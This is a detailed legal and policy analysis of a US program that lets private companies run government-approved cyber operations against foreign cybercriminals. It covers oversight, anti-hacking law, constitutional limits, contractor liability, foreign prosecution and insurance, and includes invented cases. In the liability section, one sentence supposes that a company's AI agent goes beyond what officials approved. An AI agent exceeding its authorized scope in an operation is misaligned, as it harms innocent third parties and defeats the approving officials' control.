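All these rules depend on the company noticing a problem. Devin Lynch, a former director for cyber policy in the national cyber director's office, argues in a commentary for Aspen Digital (2026) that approving an operation at the start is not the same as overseeing it. The contractor must judge whether it is about to kill someone, and it has to recognize its own mistake, stop, clean up and report itself. Damage can also spread faster than an official can intervene.

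Lynch is right about the published rules, which do not require a government employee to watch an operation as it happens. But the memorandum calls for the government's "complete oversight and control", and the directors could meet that standard by placing officials alongside the company's staff or requiring a live record of everything the staff do. Either measure would make self-reporting less important.

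### An invented example

In an invented case, a foreign ransomware crew locks the files of a medical billing firm in Pennsylvania and demands $4 million. The crew rents three servers. It keeps stolen files on the first, which is in a European country friendly to the United States. It negotiates with victims through the second, which is in a country that rarely helps American police. It relays its traffic through the third, which belongs to a small hosting firm in Ohio.

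The billing firm gives its security records to a participating company, which proposes to watch all three servers for two weeks and then disable them on the same day.

Officials first consider whether the crew is a permitted target. It is foreign and has extorted money from Americans. An intelligence agency reports that one member pays a local security officer for protection. This suggests corruption but is not clear intelligence that the state runs the crew, so the presumption of independence applies. If the officer also chose the victims, officials would have to decide whether this showed that the government was directing the crew and, if so, whether it was directing it wholly.

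Other agencies then object. The State Department believes police in the European country would seize the server there if asked. The FBI is already watching the negotiation server and hopes to identify the crew's leader within a month. Disabling it now would ruin the investigation.

The program is for use against foreign groups, and the crew is foreign wherever it rents a server, so the memorandum does not automatically rule out hacking the server in Ohio. But that server is in the United States and belongs to an American company. The Justice Department would have to ensure that the operation had any authorization it needed. Hacking the server would also have little advantage, since the FBI can take a warrant to the hosting firm.

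The directors therefore narrow the proposal. They leave the European server to the local police and the Ohio server to the FBI. They give the company written approval to watch the negotiation server for two weeks and share what it finds, but not to disable anything.

| Server | Main issue | Decision in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly European country | Local police could seize it | Ask the police; no company operation |
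| Uncooperative country | The FBI is already watching it | Company surveillance only |
| Ohio | US location and US owner | FBI seeks a warrant; no company operation |

On the fourth day, the company realizes that some of the files it has been copying come from the Ohio server, which the crew had connected to the foreign one. These files belong to the hosting firm's other customers. The memorandum requires the company to cease the operation, so it must stop watching the foreign server too. It must also follow the minimization procedures and notify the NCC, which tells the Justice Department.

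Suppose instead that on the fourth day the company had found messages about a plan to lock a Texas water utility's computers that night. It would have to tell the NCC immediately, but it could not disable the crew's server, because it had permission only to watch. The published text contains no emergency procedure, so unless the directors could review a new proposal within hours, the best response might be to warn the utility.

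Later, after the FBI has finished with the negotiation server, the company submits a new proposal to disable it. The surveillance has shown that a nearby clinic keeps its appointment system on the same machine. If the clinic treats emergencies and losing the system would probably lead to serious injuries, the directors cannot approve the operation. If it offers only routine dental care, they can, even though the clinic has done nothing wrong. The business that owns the server may not learn of the operation until something breaks, as Cooley warns hosting providers.

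### What the classified annex hides

The memorandum refers to its classified annex for the program's workflow, including deconfliction, and for how officials decide that a target qualifies and take other government interests into account.

The public therefore knows which agencies the program must consult, but not whether any of them can veto an operation, how long they have to object, who settles disputes, or what evidence officials need before they treat a group as a target. The annex might cover these points or leave them to the directors. Steptoe suggests that some details missing from the public text may be in the annex. The annex could also name someone who may approve critical outcomes, though nothing in the published text indicates this.

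The provisions on stopping and reporting, the Justice Department's review and the directors' written approval do not refer to the annex. Officials could publish the detailed rules on these subjects without necessarily revealing the annex's contents. Publishing them would help outsiders assess how well the program protects Americans.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because criminals could exploit a description of how agencies avoid interfering with one another. Obama's rules, set out in Directive 20, were also secret. The public learned the details because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the directive to The Guardian, which published it in June 2013.

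### The old interagency process

Directive 20 set out one detailed process for reviewing cyber operations. Agencies planning operations had to coordinate with the intelligence agencies and with other departments, including State, Defense, Justice and DHS. For effects operations, they also had to consult the State Department and the CIA's station chiefs in the countries where they expected effects. A White House working group handled policy questions. If agencies still disagreed, the dispute could go to the Deputies Committee, made up of departments' second-ranking officials, and then to the Principals Committee, made up of cabinet members.

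Besides the risk that two operations might collide, the Obama White House told these officials to weigh the possible loss of intelligence, the risk of retaliation, the effects on the internet's stability and on relations with other countries, and the danger of setting an unwelcome precedent. They also had to consider less intrusive alternatives and who owned the networks an operation would affect.

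| | Directive 20 | The program's published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements between agencies | Deputies Committee, then Principals Committee | No route given |
| Highest-risk operations | President approves if "significant consequences" are likely | Directors may not approve critical outcomes; no one else named |
| Effects inside the United States | President's approval, with an exception for emergencies | Any necessary authorization, after Justice Department review |
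| Consent of the country affected | Required, with exceptions | Not mentioned, though operations must respect US international obligations |
| Emergencies | Department heads could act first under strict conditions | No procedure given |

Directive 20 mainly governed military and intelligence operations. It largely exempted activities under law enforcement powers, including from its rules on foreign consent and effects inside the United States. Trump describes the program's operations as part of federal law enforcement, so most of them might have been exempt from those rules even in 2012. They would still have needed the president's approval if significant consequences were likely, and coordination with other agencies if they might disrupt those agencies' work.

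Trump revoked Directive 20 in August 2018. Critics had complained that its elaborate process delayed operations unnecessarily, while supporters thought the process was important for considering all possible repercussions, according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. Its replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, gave the military more freedom to decide on operations. A White House official said the following year that the new process was much quicker and had produced "operational success".

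Lawyers disagree about which of these models the program resembles. Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* compares its approval process to the 2018 memorandum. Cooper and Chertoff see the emphasis on deconfliction as a possible sign that the government recognizes it needs to move more slowly when it brings in companies. Both views have some merit. As in 2018, designated officials outside the White House have the power to approve operations. But they must consult almost as many departments as Directive 20 required, and if each could block an operation, the old delays might return.

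Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology doubts that the program can have both speed and careful deconfliction. He wants more operations against criminals but does not want a company to expose a Justice Department investigation just before an indictment. Giving companies more freedom makes such accidents more likely, but checking every proposal uses up the time that hiring them was supposed to save. Routine cases might move quickly if agencies kept a shared, current record of the networks they were watching. A proposal against a gang that several agencies are already watching would probably still take much longer.

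## Does US anti-hacking law allow companies to do this?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) probably allows companies to hack foreign cybercriminals for the government, as long as the government keeps close control of the operation and could lawfully have carried it out itself. This depends on reading an exemption in the act to cover contractors, which is reasonable but which no court has directly confirmed. The exemption does not relax the limits imposed by the Constitution, federal surveillance law or state law.

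### The exemption

Section 1030(f) of the CFAA exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by federal, state or local law enforcement agencies or US intelligence agencies. The White House memorandum describes the program's work as part of "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations" by federal law enforcement. Steptoe's *Cyber Offensive* notes that this wording closely matches the exemption, and Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program* infers that the White House wants the exemption to apply.

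The argument is that a law enforcement agency may hack a criminal's server if it has lawful authority. A participating company acts only on the agency's behalf, under its supervision and with written approval. The company's actions therefore count as the agency's, and the CFAA does not prohibit them.

The company needs this argument because it has no permission to enter the system. As ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* points out, the memorandum defines surveillance in the same terms the CFAA uses for the conduct it forbids. Participants also receive no authority of their own, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026).

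### Whether a contractor's hacking counts as the agency's

The exemption covers activity "of" an agency. It does not mention private parties, but it does not require government employees to do the work either.

Agencies can act only through people, and they have long used contractors. One example, from cybersect's *Is this hack-back or cyber letters-of-marque?*, is Booz Allen, which helps the NSA. If the exemption covered only employees, a contractor who did the hacking in an otherwise lawful NSA operation might be committing a crime, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

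On the other hand, Congress has mentioned contractors when it wanted to include them. The Wiretap Act expressly lets people working under a government contract carry out court-approved interceptions if a law enforcement officer supervises them. Congress added that clause in 1986, the same year it enacted the CFAA exemption, section 1030(f), which has no such clause. A court could infer that Congress left contractors out on purpose, or that it regarded supervised contractors as a normal part of police work.

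Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* (2026) makes the fullest case that the exemption covers contractors. Stener traces the idea to a 2013 discussion between the law professor Orin Kerr and the former NSA official Stewart Baker, and to a 2016 paper by Jeremy and Ariel Rabkin, who proposed that companies "borrow" an agency's authority. No court had interpreted the exemption at that point, but according to Stener, two cases have since strengthened the argument.

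One case began in August 2019, when the FBI searched the office and data center of Naicom, an internet television company in Puerto Rico, as part of a piracy investigation. According to Naicom Corporation's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), engineers from its competitors Dish Network and NagraStar took part in the search and handled its servers. Naicom sued both companies and the federal officials, alleging that the investigation was a pretext for stealing its technology. In March 2024 a federal district court dismissed the CFAA claims, finding that the private defendants' conduct was lawfully authorized investigative activity under the search warrants. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed in December 2025, adopting the lower court's reasons in a single paragraph.

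This is the program's best precedent because the court applied the exemption to private companies. But those companies were looking for evidence in the United States, alongside FBI agents and with a judge's warrant. A company in the program might work alone on a foreign server without a warrant, and might be there to destroy data. The ruling is therefore consistent with Cooper and Chertoff's statement that no court has "squarely addressed" whether the exemption protects companies that hack for the government.

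Naicom asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review the case. The Court's docket, *Naicom Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Dish Network Corporation, et al* (2026), shows that in July the government and the NagraStar defendants waived their right to respond. If the Court declines to hear the case, the ruling stands, but without the Court's endorsement.

Stener's other case offers weaker support. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, for using its servers to send spyware to about 1,400 devices, and NSO invoked the exemption. The court rejected this defense because NSO had not made even an initial showing that the exemption applied. Stener infers that a company with better evidence might succeed, but the judge did not need to decide that. EPIC's *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers* (2024) reports that NSO lost the case in December 2024. The loss does little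 to weaken the program's legal position, since EPIC describes NSO as helping authoritarian governments, and the exemption covers only American agencies.

The argument would be much stronger if government staff carried out the intrusion and the company only supplied tools and advice, which is how some lawyers read the memorandum. Companies that do the hacking themselves also face a risk from the wording of the directors' power, which is to approve operations by "personnel of their respective departments." An opponent could argue that a contractor's employees are not department personnel, so the directors had no power to approve their hacking. The operating procedures or the contracts could reduce this risk by defining "personnel."

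### What "lawfully authorized" requires

Section 1030(f) lifts a prohibition but gives an agency no power to act. The agency still needs a statute or other source of authority for the operation and, in some cases, a court order. Cooper and Chertoff think the two departments' existing powers could support criminal and national security investigations, malware removal, and takedowns of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). They add that the limits of "lawfully authorized" activity remain largely undefined.

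Under a lenient reading of the exemption, approval by the right official might be enough if the operation is within the agency's authority. Under a stricter reading, the operation must also comply with every other law that binds the agency. Naicom argued for the stricter reading, saying that the exemption cannot authorize a search that the Fourth Amendment forbids. It alleged that FBI agents and the engineers returned to its data center without a new warrant two days after the search, reset passwords and copied data. Naicom lost, and the appeals court did not explain how it dealt with the Fourth Amendment argument.

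Naicom's principle is sound, even if its account of the facts is one-sided. It would be odd to call an unconstitutional search "lawfully authorized". The memorandum is consistent with this principle, since it requires operations to have any judicial or other authorization they need before the directors approve them. But the stricter reading is risky for companies. If the Justice Department wrongly decides that an operation needs no warrant, the exemption might not apply, in which case the company would have hacked a computer illegally while following instructions. The company may not know enough about the case to spot the mistake.

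The type of operation also matters. Surveillance is plainly investigative or intelligence activity. Wiping a gang's servers is harder to describe as either, so the government would probably have to call it "protective". That description is persuasive if the gang is about to use the servers against a hospital, but less so if the gang is dormant and the aim is to punish it or make its operations more expensive. The memorandum does not rule out operations with those aims.

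### Why the president cannot settle the question

A presidential memorandum can direct the executive branch, but it cannot amend a statute. Trump's memorandum orders the NCC to comply with section 1030 and states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

Law firms describe the resulting protection differently. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) says the memorandum "purports to provide federal prosecution immunity". That overstates the protection, because the memorandum grants no immunity and is only intended to fit within the exemption. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* says that government approval addresses concerns about the CFAA, but that the statute "may remain a consideration" for companies. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* says that immunity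 from criminal or civil penalties for harming bystanders would likely require an act of Congress.

Federal prosecutors are still unlikely to charge a company that stays within its instructions, because one of the Justice Department's own officials would have approved its conduct in writing. Courts also recognize a defense for people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was legal. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so a later administration with a different view of the law could examine operations that this one approved. Cooper and colleagues advise companies not to rely on informal government promises not to prosecute. Cooper and Chertoff suggest that the government would have to address the problem in the contract or a side letter.

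### Where the FBI gets its authority

Courts have had little reason to interpret the exemption because the FBI seldom relies on it alone. According to Cooper and Chertoff, law enforcement has usually disrupted botnets and removed malware with a court's permission, in coordination with foreign partners, or both. Those partners act within their own countries.

The FBI's main tool is a search warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. To get one, investigators must persuade a judge that there is probable cause, roughly a good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime or property used in one. Until the rule was amended in 2016, judges could generally approve searches only within their own districts. A judge can now authorize the FBI to search computers elsewhere if criminals have used technology to conceal where the machines are, or if hackers have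 damaged computers in at least five districts, as often happens with a botnet.

The FBI has used such warrants to change computers as well as search them. In 2021 a court allowed it to delete hackers' malicious code from hundreds of Microsoft email servers in the United States without asking the owners first.

An American warrant has no legal force in another country. The FBI can ask local police to seize a server abroad, but that does not work if the local authorities are slow or hostile. The program would be most useful in those cases, which are also where the FBI's usual sources of authority are least available. Mayer Brown observes that intelligence agencies, acting under classified authorities, have carried out such foreign operations more often than law enforcement acting alone.

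A company working for the government should need a warrant whenever a federal agent would. Cooper and Chertoff think it is unsettled whether the program's operations need a judge's approval, and that the answer will depend on the operation and where it takes place. The likely answers for common cases are as follows.

| Operation | Authority probably needed |
|---|---|
| Searching or disabling a server in the United States | A warrant or other court order |
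| Searching a server whose location is hidden | A Rule 41 warrant if it may be in the United States |
| Searching a foreigner's server abroad | The department's own legal powers, but no US warrant |
| Spying on an American abroad for intelligence purposes | Usually an order from the foreign intelligence surveillance court |
| Intercepting messages inside the United States | A wiretap or foreign intelligence order, unless an exception applies |

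A federal statute that Naicom's petition also cites allows private people to help carry out a search warrant only if an officer asks for their help and is present. It is unclear whether an officer watching a screen in another city would count as present. The memorandum does not require anyone from the government to watch operations live, so a company carrying out a warrant without an officer present could be breaking this rule.

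### When a company becomes an agent of the state

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It restricts a private person who searches someone's files only if that person acts as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered whether the government had encouraged, endorsed and participated in a private search.

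A participating company would almost certainly meet this test, because the government selects it, approves its operation and directs its work. The company cannot easily claim to be part of the government under the CFAA and a private party under the Fourth Amendment. Closer government control strengthens its claim to the CFAA exemption but also makes it clearer that the company has to respect constitutional rights. Mayer Brown notes that these include First Amendment rights and that civil rights statutes may also apply.

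Most of the program's targets could not use the Fourth Amendment against it. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, because he had no significant voluntary connection to the United States. The same reasoning would usually apply to a foreign hacker with a server abroad, but not to an American member of the gang or an American business whose files were on the server.

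Even people whose rights a company violated might not be able to recover damages. In 2023 the First Circuit ruled against Naicom in an earlier suit over the same searches, according to Bloomberg Law's *FBI Agents, Dish Network Investigators Beat Suit Over Search* (2023). The court held that neither the federal officials nor the Dish and NagraStar investigators owed damages, because the Supreme Court has allowed people to sue federal officials for damages directly under the Constitution in only a few kinds of cases, and Naicom's claim was not one of them.

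An illegal search is more likely to cause problems in a criminal trial. A defendant could ask the judge to exclude evidence a company collected, and ComplexDiscovery expects defense lawyers to support such requests by quoting the memorandum's language about government direction and control. They would also want to know who approved the operation, what the approval covered and whether the company stayed within it. Crowell & Moring warns that the duty to disclose evidence to defendants could expose a company's hacking tools and staff in court. Prosecutors may therefore have to choose between using a company's evidence and keeping its methods secret.

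### Wiretap and foreign intelligence law

Section 1030(f) begins with the words "This section", so its exemption applies only to the CFAA. Baker McKenzie points out that the memorandum leaves the Electronic Communications Privacy Act unchanged, including the part that protects stored messages. That act also updated the Wiretap Act, which restricts the interception of messages in transit.

The Wiretap Act, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *When Governments Hack People*, lets a judge approve interceptions within the court's territory, or elsewhere in the United States if investigators use a mobile device. A judge therefore cannot issue an ordinary wiretap order for a server abroad. But courts have generally held that the act does not apply to interceptions outside the country, so investigators may not need an order there.

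But it may be hard to tell where a remote interception happens. In telephone cases, courts have treated the place where agents first listen to a call as one place of interception. If the same reasoning applied to hacking, an analyst in Virginia who read a gang's messages live from a foreign server might be intercepting them in Virginia. If the gang used the server to negotiate with its victims, many of the messages would come from Americans. The Wiretap Act usually wouldn't cover copying messages that had already arrived, though other restrictions might apply.

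The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs much of the government's intelligence surveillance. Mayer Brown asks whether collection under the program would count as "electronic surveillance" under this law. That depends on where the company collects the information and whom it targets. Spying on a foreigner through a foreign server often falls outside the definition, but targeting an American generally requires an order from a special court. Cooper and Chertoff expect the program's rules on Americans to resemble FISA's rules for surveillance of Americans abroad.

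FISA makes it a crime to conduct electronic surveillance "under color of law", meaning with the apparent authority of the government, unless a statute authorizes it. Working for the government, which is the basis of the company's defense under the CFAA, could therefore be an element of the offense under FISA. Because an operation that is legal under one of these laws could violate another, a company would need the Justice Department to consider each law separately.

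### State law and the Neagle case

Most states have their own laws against hacking. Cooper and colleagues cite those of New York, California and Virginia. A company could come under a state's law if its staff work there or if it accidentally enters a computer there, and section 1030(f) does not protect it from state charges. State law can apply to the same conduct as the CFAA. The court that ruled against NSO also found that the company had violated California's computer crime statute, according to Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp.

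A state prosecutor does not answer to the Justice Department and could charge a company over an operation the department approved. The company's best defense would be immunity under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law override conflicting state law. Courts have used the clause to stop states from prosecuting federal officers for doing their jobs.

The doctrine goes back to *In re Neagle* (1890). David Neagle, a deputy US marshal, was guarding Supreme Court Justice Stephen Field when a man attacked Field. Neagle shot the attacker dead, and California held him on a murder charge. The Supreme Court ordered his release because he had been carrying out a federal duty. No statute specifically told marshals to guard justices, but the attorney general had arranged for Neagle to do so, and the Court held that this was enough. This part of the ruling helps the program, which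 also relies on instructions from the executive branch.

Cooper and Chertoff think it unclear whether the immunity extends to private actors. A good argument for extending it is that a state could block a federal operation just as effectively by jailing a contractor as by jailing an agent. But a court might hesitate to give a company the same protection as Neagle, who was a federal officer, because the company volunteers for the work and has a commercial interest in it. Even officers have immunity only for conduct that federal law authorized and that they reasonably considered necessary, so a company that exceeded its approval could lose any immunity it had.

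The company could probably move a state case against it to federal court. A federal statute allows this for people "acting under" a federal officer if they have a plausible federal defense.

### What Congress could settle

Courts may not resolve these questions soon. The Justice Department has little reason to prosecute a company it directed, and foreign criminals would take a risk by suing in the United States. A ruling is more likely if a defendant challenges a company's evidence or the innocent owner of a damaged server sues, but either would first have to find out about the operation.

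Congress could remove the main uncertainty by adding a sentence to section 1030(f) that covers contractors acting under an agency's written direction. It could also decide whether a judge must approve operations abroad, whether states may prosecute participating companies, and what happens if a company follows an approval that turns out to be unlawful. Congress could not exempt companies from the Fourth Amendment while they act for the government.

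The most relevant recent bill is the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act. Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative Tim Burchett of Tennessee, both Republicans, introduced it on 15 July 2026, four weeks before Trump signed the memorandum. According to ComplexDiscovery, the bill would let the president commission private operators to act against foreign cyber threats and would bar lawsuits over the conduct it authorizes. The operators would have to post security bonds and keep logs, and could earn bounties from the money they recovered.

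The bill would give companies express permission from Congress, which the program lacks, but only if they receive a letter of marque from the president. A participating company with only a Justice Department or DHS contract would presumably still depend on section 1030(f). Schweikert's 2025 bill has the same limitation. The Lee and Burchett bills went to the Senate and House foreign affairs committees, and neither chamber had passed them by August. These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it enacts them first.

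## What would protect a company from lawsuits, foreign prosecution and losses?

A participating company that follows a lawful order exactly has a good defense against lawsuits in American courts. It has much less protection abroad, and the memorandum does not oblige the government to cover the company's losses. The memorandum grants no immunity, and Cooper and Chertoff point out that it also does not address third-party lawsuits, foreign law, insurance or indemnification (a government promise to cover a contractor's losses or legal liabilities). The operating procedures and the contracts could fill some of these gaps, but others would need an act of Congress or a foreign government's agreement.

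### Lawsuits in American courts

Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, but its contractors do not automatically share this immunity. They rely on narrower defenses that the Supreme Court has developed.

The most relevant defense comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and the redirected water washed away almost 100 acres of farmland. The Court held that the company owed the landowners nothing, because the government had validly authorized the work and the company had done only what it was told to do.

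In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the contract required. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrides such claims if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. This defense would mainly help a company that sold hacking tools to the program, while a company that carried out operations would rely on *Yearsley*.

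The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the limits of both defenses in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The blast permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, and Hencely sued Fluor for negligence. The Army had found that Fluor failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. A lower court threw out the suit because Fluor was supporting combat operations under military command. The justices voted six to three to revive it because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct Hencely complained of.

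Cooper and Chertoff, who call the case *Fluor v. Hencely*, conclude that a participating company could face significant liability if it or its AI agent goes beyond what was approved.

A company could also be liable for choices that the approval left open. The Court repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but does not specify how to build it. The manufacturer can be liable for leaving out a safety feature that state law requires. By the same reasoning, a company told only to take a gang's server offline might have to pay if it chose a method that destroyed other people's data. An approval that specified the method would protect the company better.

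Following government orders does not protect a company from liability if the government had no power to give them. The Court recalled an 1804 case in which a naval captain seized a Danish ship on the orders of the secretary of the navy. The captain had to pay the owner damages, despite his good intentions, because the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed. A participating company could also be liable if a court later found that its operation needed a warrant it did not have.

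Even a company with a good defense may spend years in court. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, a February 2026 ruling that FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court held that *Yearsley* gives contractors a defense to liability, not immunity from suit. If a judge rejects the defense before trial, the contractor cannot appeal until the trial court has finished with the case. The suit against GEO, which runs an immigration detention center, began in 2014 and had not reached trial when the Court ruled.

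A participating company would also have to show what the directors had approved, and those details might be classified. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, warned that the suit could lead to demands for sensitive government documents. If the government withheld such documents, a participating company might be unable to prove that it had followed instructions. But judges sometimes dismiss a case that cannot proceed without exposing state secrets, and a dismissal would help the company.

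### Foreign courts and prosecutors

The directors' approval has no legal force in other countries, where breaking into a computer is usually a crime even if a foreign government ordered it. About 80 countries, including the United States, have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires them to outlaw unauthorized access. A foreign prosecutor could charge both the company and the employees who did the hacking. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department lawyer, told the Institute for Security and Technology webinar that the US government cannot protect companies from foreign civil or criminal law.

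Employees might claim the immunity that international law gives officials acting for their state. It is doubtful that this covers contractors, and courts have refused it even to government employees over covert operations in the court's own country. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence, most of them CIA officers, over the abduction of a Muslim cleric in Milan. Portuguese police arrested one of them, Sabrina De Sousa, in 2015, and she spent more than a year fighting her transfer to Italy.

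As her case suggests, the main danger for staff is travel. The State Department can refuse to extradite someone who stays in the United States, but it cannot stop a third country from extraditing a traveler under a treaty with the country bringing the charges. Prosecutors may keep charges secret until an arrest, so an employee might learn of them only at an airport. The risk would continue after the employee left the company.

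Firms with offices abroad have more to lose. Police could search those offices and question local staff who knew nothing about the operation, and courts could freeze the firm's bank accounts. Governments could also respond without charging anyone, through sanctions, travel restrictions and trade measures, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how the program would protect companies from these.

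Jen Ellis of the consultancy NextJenSecurity suggested at the webinar that cautious large companies might subcontract the work to firms that operate only in the United States, although it is unclear whether the program would allow this. Subcontracting would not necessarily protect the larger company from lawsuits either. Hencely sued Fluor even though the Bagram bomber worked for a subcontractor.

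### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, the directors approve an operation by a Virginia company against a phishing gang that rents space on a server in Portugal. A Portuguese shoe retailer with no connection to the gang runs its online shop from the same server. The operation disables the whole server, and the retailer loses $600,000 in sales and order records.

The operation was covert, but suppose a leak reveals the company's part in it.

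If the retailer sues in the United States, the wording of the approval will probably decide the case. If the directors knew the machine was shared and still lawfully ordered the company to disable it, *Yearsley* should protect the company. If they approved action only against the gang's files, and the company's engineers crashed the machine by mistake, the company has exceeded its authority and must defend itself like any other business. The outcome would be much less certain if the approval was to "disrupt the gang's hosting" and didn't specify a method.

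The retailer could instead sue in Portugal, where the court would not have to recognize American defenses for contractors. If the retailer won, it could collect from the company's assets there and probably elsewhere in the European Union. To collect from the company's assets in Virginia, it would have to persuade an American court to enforce the judgment.

A suit against the US government would probably fail. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over harm caused by federal employees, but it excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and generally excludes harm caused by contractors. So the company may be the only American defendant the retailer could recover anything from.

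The hosting firm could also sue the company for the cost of repairs and lost customers. The retailer might sue the hosting firm, though hosting contracts often limit compensation for outages. If the company had to pay either of them, it could recover the money from the US government only if its contract allowed this. Portuguese prosecutors could open a criminal case even if the company had followed its instructions exactly.

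### Insurance, retaliation, investors and customers

The company's ordinary insurance might not pay the retailer. Policies commonly exclude deliberate illegal acts, and an insurer could argue that the hacking was illegal in Portugal. Many cyber policies also exclude some state-backed attacks, and the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required such exclusions in standalone cyber policies since 2023. Its strictest model clauses exclude any loss from a cyber operation conducted by or on behalf of a state, which seems to describe the program's effects operations. Other versions exclude only attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

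These exclusions also affect cover for retaliation. A normal cyber policy would probably pay if the gang retaliated by stealing the company's data, but the insurer might refuse if a government that protected the gang did it. The insurer might also try to cancel the policy if the company had not disclosed its hacking work, though the company might not have been allowed to disclose classified work. A participating company would probably need a specially written policy, and insurers would have no past claims to help set the price.

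Retaliation is a serious possibility because participating companies would hold sensitive information and have close ties to the government. Lee Kim, an adviser quoted in IANS's *When Companies Become Cyber Combatants* (2026), thinks this could make them high-value targets. IANS, a research firm for security executives, recommends that companies keep hacking teams and their infrastructure separate from the rest of the business, which would make it harder for an attacker to move between the two. A gang could still attack the company's main network directly. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that foreign attacks could also hit companies outside the program.

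Publicly traded companies also have duties to investors. Cooper and Chertoff advise them to consider whether taking part in a covert operation is "material", meaning important enough to investors that securities law may require disclosure. A small contract might not be material, but a major retaliatory breach probably would be. Securities rules generally require a public company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay the report if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Even with a delay, a company might eventually have to explain to its shareholders why a gang had singled it out. Lisa Perdelwitz, another IANS adviser, says the memorandum gives boards little reason to conclude that taking these risks is in shareholders' interests.

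The greatest loss for some companies might be foreign customers. Security software often has deep access to the networks it protects, and a customer might fear that a firm hacking for the US government would misuse that access. The US banned sales of software from the Russian security firm Kaspersky in 2024 because of a similar fear about the Russian government. Insurance and indemnification would not normally make up for the loss of these customers.

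Bailey told the webinar that certain laws let telecoms and cloud companies take steps to protect themselves, but that they lose some of those powers when they act as the government's proxy.

### Companies that only share information

A business that gives threat information to a participating company takes a smaller risk, but the memorandum offers it no new protection either. It would depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the law protects companies from liability, including antitrust liability, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the government. Cooper and Chertoff think that sharing under this law could also keep the information from being disclosed further and preserve legal privilege.

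The law may not fit the program well. It covers sharing for a "cybersecurity purpose", which broadly means protecting computer systems or the data on them. Helping to disable a server from which a gang is attacking a bank might qualify, but it is less clear that planning an operation against a dormant gang would. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks whether a participating company would count as a federal or a non-federal entity under the law, and whether suppliers of information would be protected if its use caused accidental damage. For example, a bank might supply an internet address that criminals used last month but that now belongs to someone else.

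The law's future is also uncertain. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only through short-term funding bills. The latest extension ran to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

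A long extension of the cyber information-sharing law has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. He wants it to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced a bill to fund the government through 19 March that would also extend the law again, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

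Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire is expected to succeed Paul as chair. She has co-sponsored a bill to extend the law through fiscal 2035, so a long renewal looks more likely in 2027 than it did this year.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that the uncertainty had not changed sharing much but might have discouraged new organizations from starting. That could hurt the program, because participating companies would need new agreements with the victims of cybercrime.

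### What the government could offer

The simplest remedy would be a contract clause in which the government promises to reimburse a company for judgments, settlements and legal costs. But the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so they generally cannot agree to pay whatever a company might owe. They can promise a fixed maximum and set that money aside. A standard clause in contracts that reimburse a company's costs covers some uninsured liabilities to third parties, but only if money is available when the claim arises.

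Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows a much broader promise. Authorized agencies can indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks without having the money in hand, if this would help national defense. The indemnity can cover other people's claims and the contractor's own uninsured losses, unless senior managers acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct.

This law is probably the best existing option for the program, but it has two drawbacks. Officials would have to explain how a law enforcement operation against, for example, a gang of romance scammers helps national defense. The law's authorized users also include DHS but not the Justice Department, so the president would have to add the department or leave the riskiest contracts to DHS.

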